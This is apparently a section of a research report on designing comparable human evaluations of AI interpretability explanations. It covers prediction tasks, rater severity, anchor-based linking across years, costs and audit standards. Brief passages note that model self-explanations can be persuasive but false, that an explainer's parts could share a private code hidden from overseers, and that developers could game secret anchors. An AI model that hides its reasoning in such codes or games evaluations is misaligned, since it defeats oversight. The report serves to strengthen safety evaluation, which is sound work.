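In a prediction task, raters answer a question that has a right answer instead of judging whether an explanation is good. The largest study here, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested explanations of 767 units, or individual components, from nine vision models. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. The study is now mainly of historical interest because of the models it covers.

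Each explanation was a set of example images, nine that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either real photographs or images generated to raise or lower the unit's activation. Participants saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After passing practice trials, they completed 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones that checked their attention.

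Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, old and new, with the same task and the same kind of participants. With real photographs as the explanation, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The shared setup makes this comparison between generations unusually sound, because drift between years could not affect it.

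The 80% accuracy depended on easy questions. The two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. When the researchers kept the explanations the same but used slightly less extreme test photographs for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance.

Measured accuracy also depended on which responses were included. About 43% of the responses failed the quality checks, some only because the person had taken part before. If attentive people are right 80% of the time and a fifth of the sample is guessing, overall accuracy falls to 74%.

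### Predicting a language model's answers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each follow-up altered the first question in one of seven ways, such as replacing a word, adding a relevant fact or reversing an assumption.

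| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict GPT-4, but the gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. People's confidence in their ability to predict the model rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a study that measured only confidence would have reported a large benefit.

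Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found a similar gap between how people felt and how they performed. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits. One group received useful explanations of the correct choices, another received explanations that added no information, and a third received none. On a later test without help, their average errors were 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 years respectively. The group given useful explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones, but the two were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Their ratings of how much the explanations helped were inconclusive. The study tested how well people learned a task, not how well they could predict an AI model.

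The details of a prediction task determine what it measures. In the study by Jin and colleagues, annotators made predictions from descriptions they had written themselves. Their success could partly reflect what they remembered from the example texts, so it doesn't show that the descriptions would help another reader.

### Skill and difficulty take the place of severity

A strict person and a lenient person who make the same predictions get the same success rate, because the model's behaviour determines which predictions are right. But success still depends on the person's skill and the question's difficulty. Ignoring lucky guesses, we can write

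log(P / (1 − P)) = helpfulness of the explanation + skill − difficulty,

where P is the probability of a correct prediction. This has the same form as the Rasch equation. If helpfulness minus difficulty is 1, a person with a skill of 0.5 is right 82% of the time and a person with a skill of −0.5 is right 62% of the time. Comparing success rates from two rater pools can therefore mislead just as comparing average ratings can.

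The difficulty of the questions can affect accuracy far more than the explanations do. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the type of question, while explanations added two percentage points overall. Two laboratories could therefore report very different results for the same explanations if they used different questions.

Measuring the gain over a predictor's accuracy without the explanation removes part of this problem, but the gain also depends on the predictor's skill. Hong and Roth repeated their test with two AI judges as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, partly because the stronger one had less room to improve. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI models trained to explain their own behaviour gave specific, confident explanations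 that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak AI predictors and misled strong ones. Neither result shows how people of different skill would respond, and Hong and Roth's AI judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

### Rankings, trends and pass marks

| Format | Ranking | Trend | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Needs balanced or overlapping raters | Needs old explanations scored again | Possible, but depends on the raters' standard |
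| Paired comparison | Well suited, if raters share criteria | Needs old explanations in the new round | Needs a reference explanation at the pass line |
| Prediction task | Needs equally hard questions and similar people | Also needs a test without explanations in each round | Well suited, once the questions and people are fixed |

When researchers need a ranking but can't balance raters across methods, paired comparisons are the simplest way to deal with severity. They suit criteria such as clarity, where a user's preference is relevant evidence. For faithfulness, a ranking by preference may put the most convincing explanation first rather than the most faithful one.

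Trends over time are hard to measure in every format. In a prediction task, a new model's behaviour may be easier or harder to predict than its predecessor's, regardless of the quality of its explanations. Suppose people predict last year's model correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, and this year's model 80% without and 85% with. Success with explanations has risen by 10 percentage points, but the contribution of the explanations has fallen from 15 points to 5.

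Paired comparisons can carry an existing pass mark forward but can't create one. *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking* (Williamson, 2022) describes how exam boards can use them this way. Examiners mark scripts as usual, and comparisons help decide where to put the grade boundaries from one exam series to the next. A developer could likewise require new explanations to beat one that is just good enough, but someone would first have to decide which explanation that is.

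A prediction task can define "good enough" as, for example, correct predictions in 90% of cases. The requirement has to specify the cases and the people as well as the percentage. In the vision study, explanations that would have passed a 75% requirement on the most extreme photographs did much worse on slightly less extreme ones. A safety reviewer is likely to care most about the unusual cases that an easy test leaves out.

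## A study design for comparable safety evaluations

How comparable ratings need to be depends on the decision they support. Researchers may want to know which explanation method works best, a developer may want to know whether people can still follow explanations of each new model, and an auditor may have to decide whether explanations are good enough to rely on.

| Decision | Comparability needed | What the study must include |
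|---|---|---|
| Rank methods within one study | Equal treatment of the methods | Every rater scores every method equally often |
| Track explanations of successive models | One scale for all years | Anchor explanations that each year's raters score |
| Rely on explanations in an audit | A fixed pass standard, and ratings that track faithfulness | False explanations, and experiments on the model |

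Ranking takes the least work. Suppose the variances are the same as before (0.25 between a method's explanations and 0.5 for noise), and 12 raters each score ten explanations from each of two methods. These 240 ratings give a standard error of 0.11 points for the difference between the methods, and the study needs no anchors. Tracking needs anchors because raters' standards may change between years. Only the audit needs an absolute standard, since every explanation could be inadequate even if a method ranks first or a trend stays flat.

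### Two laboratories over three years

Suppose laboratories A and B each release a model every year and want to track how clear the models' explanations are on a five-point scale. Each year, each laboratory supplies 12 raters and 120 new explanations. Two raters, one from each laboratory, score each new explanation, and each rater gets ten new explanations from each laboratory. Every rater also scores 20 anchors, which are unlabelled and mixed in with the new explanations.

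The anchors come in blocks of 12. Five blocks are in use at any time, and each year a new block replaces the oldest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New explanations (A + B) | 120 + 120 | 120 + 120 | 120 + 120 |
| Anchor blocks in use | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
| Anchors shared with the previous year | – | 48 | 48 |
| Ratings of new explanations | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Ratings of anchors | 480 | 480 | 480 |

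Each block contains three sets, called a, b and c, of four anchors each. The raters form three groups, each with four people from every laboratory, and every rater scores one set from each of the five blocks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set a | Set b | Set c |
| Group 2 | Set b | Set c | Set a |
| Group 3 | Set c | Set a | Set b |

Eight people score each anchor every year, but nobody sees the same anchor twice, so nobody can repeat a remembered score. The groups score different anchors within a year, so they have to be compared through new explanations that both groups score. Each rater in group A shares one or two of these with every rater in group B.

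This is more overlap than Zhang and Esposito recommend after their study of the AI interviewer. They advise having two raters score a fraction of every batch, keeping at least one rater on all batches, and estimating rater effects within batches before reporting a trend.

### Analysing the ratings

The simplest analysis subtracts the change in the shared anchors' average from the change in the new explanations' average. The example below uses invented results.

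| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, raw average | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Lab B, raw average | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Change in shared anchors since the previous year | – | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Lab A, on the year 1 scale | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Lab B, on the year 1 scale | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

A's explanations seemed worse in the second year because the raters had become stricter. The correction works whether individual raters became stricter or stricter raters joined, because each rater scores the same mix of anchors and new explanations.

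Analysts can then check the result on the logit scale with a many-facet Rasch model. They fit all three years together, give each anchor one quality value for the whole period, and estimate each rater's severity separately for each year. Each rater gives 40 scores a year, more than the 30 that Linacre suggests.

Both analyses assume that a change in standards affects anchors and new explanations equally. Analysts can test this by leaving out one block at a time and by comparing different kinds of anchors. If scores have risen only for fluent but false anchors, the raters have become easier to fool, and no single correction will be right for all explanations.

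### How many anchors are enough

The anchors must be precise enough to reveal the smallest change that would affect a decision. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level, that change must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

In the two-wave study of research ideas by Zhang and colleagues, 63 researchers rated the same idea twice on a scale from 0 to 10, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the average change was 2.2 / √63 = 0.28, so the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.8 points or more. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take (2.2 / 0.10)², or roughly 490 pairs of scores.

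Having each person score several anchors twice is cheaper than recruiting 490 people. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for future studies, but used one repeated idea per person because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. However, pairs from the same person are not independent, because someone who has become more generous will tend to raise all their scores. Let h be the share of the variance in the changes that comes from such personal shifts. With R raters and m anchors each,

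standard error = 2.2 × √([1 + (m − 1)h] / (R × m)).

The table applies this to 63 raters.

| Anchors per rater | Pairs | Standard error if pairs were independent | Standard error if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 252 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 504 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1,260 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Giving each rater eight anchors would provide more than 490 pairs but still miss the target. Even with unlimited anchors, the standard error would stay at about 0.12, because only adding raters averages out their personal shifts. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a study with one anchor per rater can't estimate it.

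Personal shifts matter less in the two-laboratory design. A rater who has become more generous raises the scores of anchors and new explanations alike, so the subtraction removes the shift. But raters who score the same anchor also share anything peculiar to it, such as a reference that has gone out of date. Suppose these individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the five-point scale. With 48 shared anchors and 384 ratings of them each year, the variance of the correction is

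0.3² / 48 + 2 × 0.5 / 384 = 0.0045,

which gives a standard error of 0.07. If all 24 raters had scored the same 16 anchors, the number of ratings would be the same but the standard error would be 0.09. With a single anchor, it would be 0.36.

The estimated year-to-year change in one laboratory's explanations has a standard error of 0.11, including the uncertainty in the new explanations' averages, so the design can detect a change of about 0.3 points. Leaving out the anchors would reduce the standard error to 0.09, but the estimate would then include any change in the raters' standards.

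The laboratories may be unwilling to show each other explanations of unreleased models. If each laboratory scores only its own new explanations, the comparison between laboratories depends entirely on the anchors. The standard error of the difference between laboratories in a given year then rises from 0.09 to 0.12. The laboratories must also assume that the two panels differ in severity by the same amount on new explanations as on anchors.

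### Cost

The study requires 2,880 ratings over three years, half of them for anchors. Adding two more criteria would triple the number of scores but not the reading time.

The cost depends mostly on the task. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 200 online participants £3 each to make 40 predictions about a simulated AI. The median session took about 12 minutes. At that rate, the 72 sessions of 40 ratings in the two-laboratory design would cost £216. If specialists need five minutes to examine the evidence for each rating, the same design would take 240 hours of their time.

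Automated metrics may not measure what people perceive, although they would be cheaper than human ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common metrics aligned only weakly with human ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter the output. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve the alignment.

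Yearly rounds may also be too infrequent for a system that changes often. Zhang and Esposito show that the best interval between evaluations is approximately √(2c / (κq)), where c is the cost of a round, q is how fast the system's quality varies, and κ (kappa) is the cost of acting on outdated results. If a round costs four times as much, the best interval is therefore twice as long. For the AI interviewer, they estimate that the uncertainty after about five weeks was as large as the biggest change they had seen after an update. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

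### Rules for choosing anchors

Anchors should cover the whole scale, since raters may become stricter about weak explanations but not strong ones. In the two-laboratory design, each block could contain three poor explanations, three middling ones, three good ones and three that are fluent but false. Researchers can sort the explanations using pilot scores, but should then discard those scores and use the first full round as the baseline, because regression to the mean would otherwise look like drift.

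The fluent but false anchors are the most important for safety. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Researchers can make such an anchor by taking a well-supported explanation, replacing the cause it names with one that sounds equally likely, and confirming by experiment that changing the new cause does not affect the model's output.

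*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) showed that hidden items with known answers are practical in interpretability research. People judged how closely 102 texts resembled examples that activated a feature. Of these texts, 24 also activated the feature and 16 were written for unrelated features. The raters called 96% of the activating texts closely related or indistinguishable, and none of the unrelated ones. But those controls were easy, and a plausible falsehood would be a harder test.

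Some anchors should stay secret, because a developer that knows them all can coach its raters or tune its explanations to resemble the high-scoring ones. The two-laboratory design allows the developers to publish each block of anchors when they retire it, so outsiders can eventually examine it.

Retiring anchors also removes those that are out of date, for example because they describe an obsolete model. Researchers should set the retirement schedule in advance and depart from it only for a documented fault, so that they don't drop anchors just because the scores have moved.

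No comparison should depend on a single anchor, given the standard error of 0.36. When Uto simulated slight changes between tests in about half of the shared raters and tasks, accurate linking needed one or two more of them. Raters should be required to score the anchors. In the medical exam studied by Yeates and colleagues, 76% of examiners volunteered to score the linking videos. Reducing this to 60% barely changed the adjustments to students' scores (the median correlation with the original adjustments was 0.95), but at 50% the correlation fell to 0.78.

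### Rater training and its limits

*EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of school mathematics and science problems, provides a useful model for training. The researchers trained the raters, had them score five practice explanations, and checked their agreement. All 20 raters then scored the same 30 explanations on seven criteria. A practice round can reveal a misunderstood instruction, but five explanations are too few to measure severity, because with the noise assumed above, the estimated difference in severity between two raters would have a standard error of 0.45 points.

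Training can bring raters close together. In the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli used, the two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale. But the 18 trained examiners of German still differed by more than a full level, and Yeates and colleagues note that differences between medical examiners have persisted despite training.

Practice didn't make up for bad explanations in the study by Baer and colleagues. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback, but average accuracy rose clearly above chance during practice only in the group with fully correct explanations.

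Changes in rater training can also distort a trend in scores. If the laboratories teach raters to spot fluent falsehoods in the second year, scores may fall even though the explanations haven't changed. The laboratories should keep the training materials the same and train new raters on retired anchors. If the aim is to learn what ordinary users find clear, they should not train raters extensively, because trained raters no longer represent those users.

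The evidence for these practices comes from different fields.

| Practice | Tested on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with methods hidden | AI explanations | Google DeepMind's two autoencoder studies |
| Objective test alongside ratings | AI explanations | Baer and colleagues |
| Hidden items with known answers | Other AI outputs | Tian and colleagues |
| Same item in two rounds | Other AI outputs | Zhang and colleagues |
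| Overlapping raters across rounds | Other AI outputs | Zhang and Esposito |
| Fixed anchors for AI judges | Educational testing only | Sunkavalli |
| Shared anchors for separate human pools | Educational testing only | Yeates and colleagues; Uto |
| Extra anchors in case some drift | Educational testing only | Uto (simulations) |

None of these studies combined all the practices, so a first trial of the full design should itself test whether the anchors work.

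### Evidence for an audit

High ratings alone can't show an auditor that explanations are faithful. Baer and colleagues tested how ratings relate to understanding when explanations are partly wrong. Participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from curves, each with a highlighted region that supposedly determined the decision. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The last column shows how much people's accuracy would vary by chance alone with 20 test questions.

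| Correctness of explanation | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 24 points | 10 points |
| 85% | 62% | 18 points | 11 points |
| 70% | 54% | 13 points | 11 points |
| 55% | 53% | 13 points | 11 points |

Participants also rated the explanations on items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. At 70% and 55%, this is unsurprising, because nearly everyone was guessing and so their understanding differed little. The result at 85% is more worrying, because people's accuracy varied much more than chance would explain. The analysis was exploratory, and with 51 people in that group it could have missed a correlation below about 0.3. Still, an auditor doesn't know in advance whether an explanation is correct, so it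 is risky to rely on ratings that may be informative only for correct explanations.

Before using ratings in an audit, researchers should check whether raters can tell true explanations from false ones. Each year of the two-laboratory design includes 15 good anchors and 15 fluent but false ones. The difference between the two groups' average ratings would have a standard error of about 0.20, so researchers could detect a difference of 0.6 points. But an auditor also needs to know how often an individual false explanation would pass. If none of the 15 passes, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would need to test 59 false explanations and have none pass, so the audit needs its own, larger set of false explanations.

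The auditor must also say what counts as false. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model marks a message as urgent if it contains both "pay" and "today", or both "call" and "now", and a message contains all four words. One explanation highlights "pay" and "today", and another highlights "pay" and "call".

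| Highlighted words | Output if only these words remain | Output if these words are removed |
|---|---|---|
| "pay", "today" | Still urgent | Still urgent |
| "pay", "call" | Not urgent | Not urgent |

Highlighting "pay" and "today" does better on a test of *sufficiency* (whether the highlighted words alone produce the output), but highlighting "pay" and "call" does better on a test of *comprehensiveness* (whether removing the highlighted words changes the output). An auditor who chooses the criterion after seeing the results could justify either explanation.

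The chosen test must also be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one part describes a model's internal state in words and another part reconstructs the state from that description. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true in its ordinary sense, because the two parts could be using the words as a private code.

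In an audit, faithfulness ratings are worth using only when experiments on the model are impractical and the raters have passed a test that includes false explanations.

### What to publish

Other researchers can compare a study's ratings with their own only if they have more than the averages.

| Publish | What it allows readers to do |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater, with the rater's pool and expertise | Estimate severity and follow returning raters |
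| The date and time of each score | Look for drift and tiredness |
| Who scored what, and in what order | Check balance and overlap |
| The full rubric, instructions and training materials | See whether the question changed |
| Retired anchors, and digital fingerprints of secret ones | Link new raters, and later confirm that nobody altered the secret anchors |
| Every raw score | Repeat the analysis or try another model |

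Reporting standards for AI evaluations call for some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for at least the number of human graders and their qualifications. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further and calls for details of how researchers built the rubric, recruited the judges and assessed agreement between them. A safety report could include all these details and still not let outsiders separate the graders' severity from the quality of what they graded.

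Recent interpretability papers often report human evaluations as summary figures. *SAEExplainer* (2026) had three annotators use explanations to pick which of two texts would activate a feature, and reports an average of 43.67 correct out of 50 for the best method. That average could come from scores of 44, 44 and 43, or from 50, 50 and 31. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts predicted whether features would respond to 30 passages, and their averaged answers were correct for 27. Averaging makes the result more reliable but hides whether one expert was much more cautious than the rest.

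Liu and colleagues report agreement between their two raters in detail and publish the rubric for their AI judge. The rubric shows why publishing full rubrics matters. An explanation of how a feature's inputs relate to its effects gets a 1 if no relation is supported, but a 2 if the evidence contradicts the proposed relation. Many people would reverse that order, and a reader who saw only the average scores wouldn't know which order the judge used.

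Fuller publication is feasible. Baer and colleagues released their anonymised data, analysis scripts and the code that generated their materials, and Zhang and colleagues released the original survey responses. Sunkavalli released the results of all 110,571 requests to AI judges. Copyright prevented him from republishing the English essays, so he published the scores with each essay's official number and a program that checks whether a reader has the right file. Developers could likewise publish the scores of secret anchors without revealing their text.
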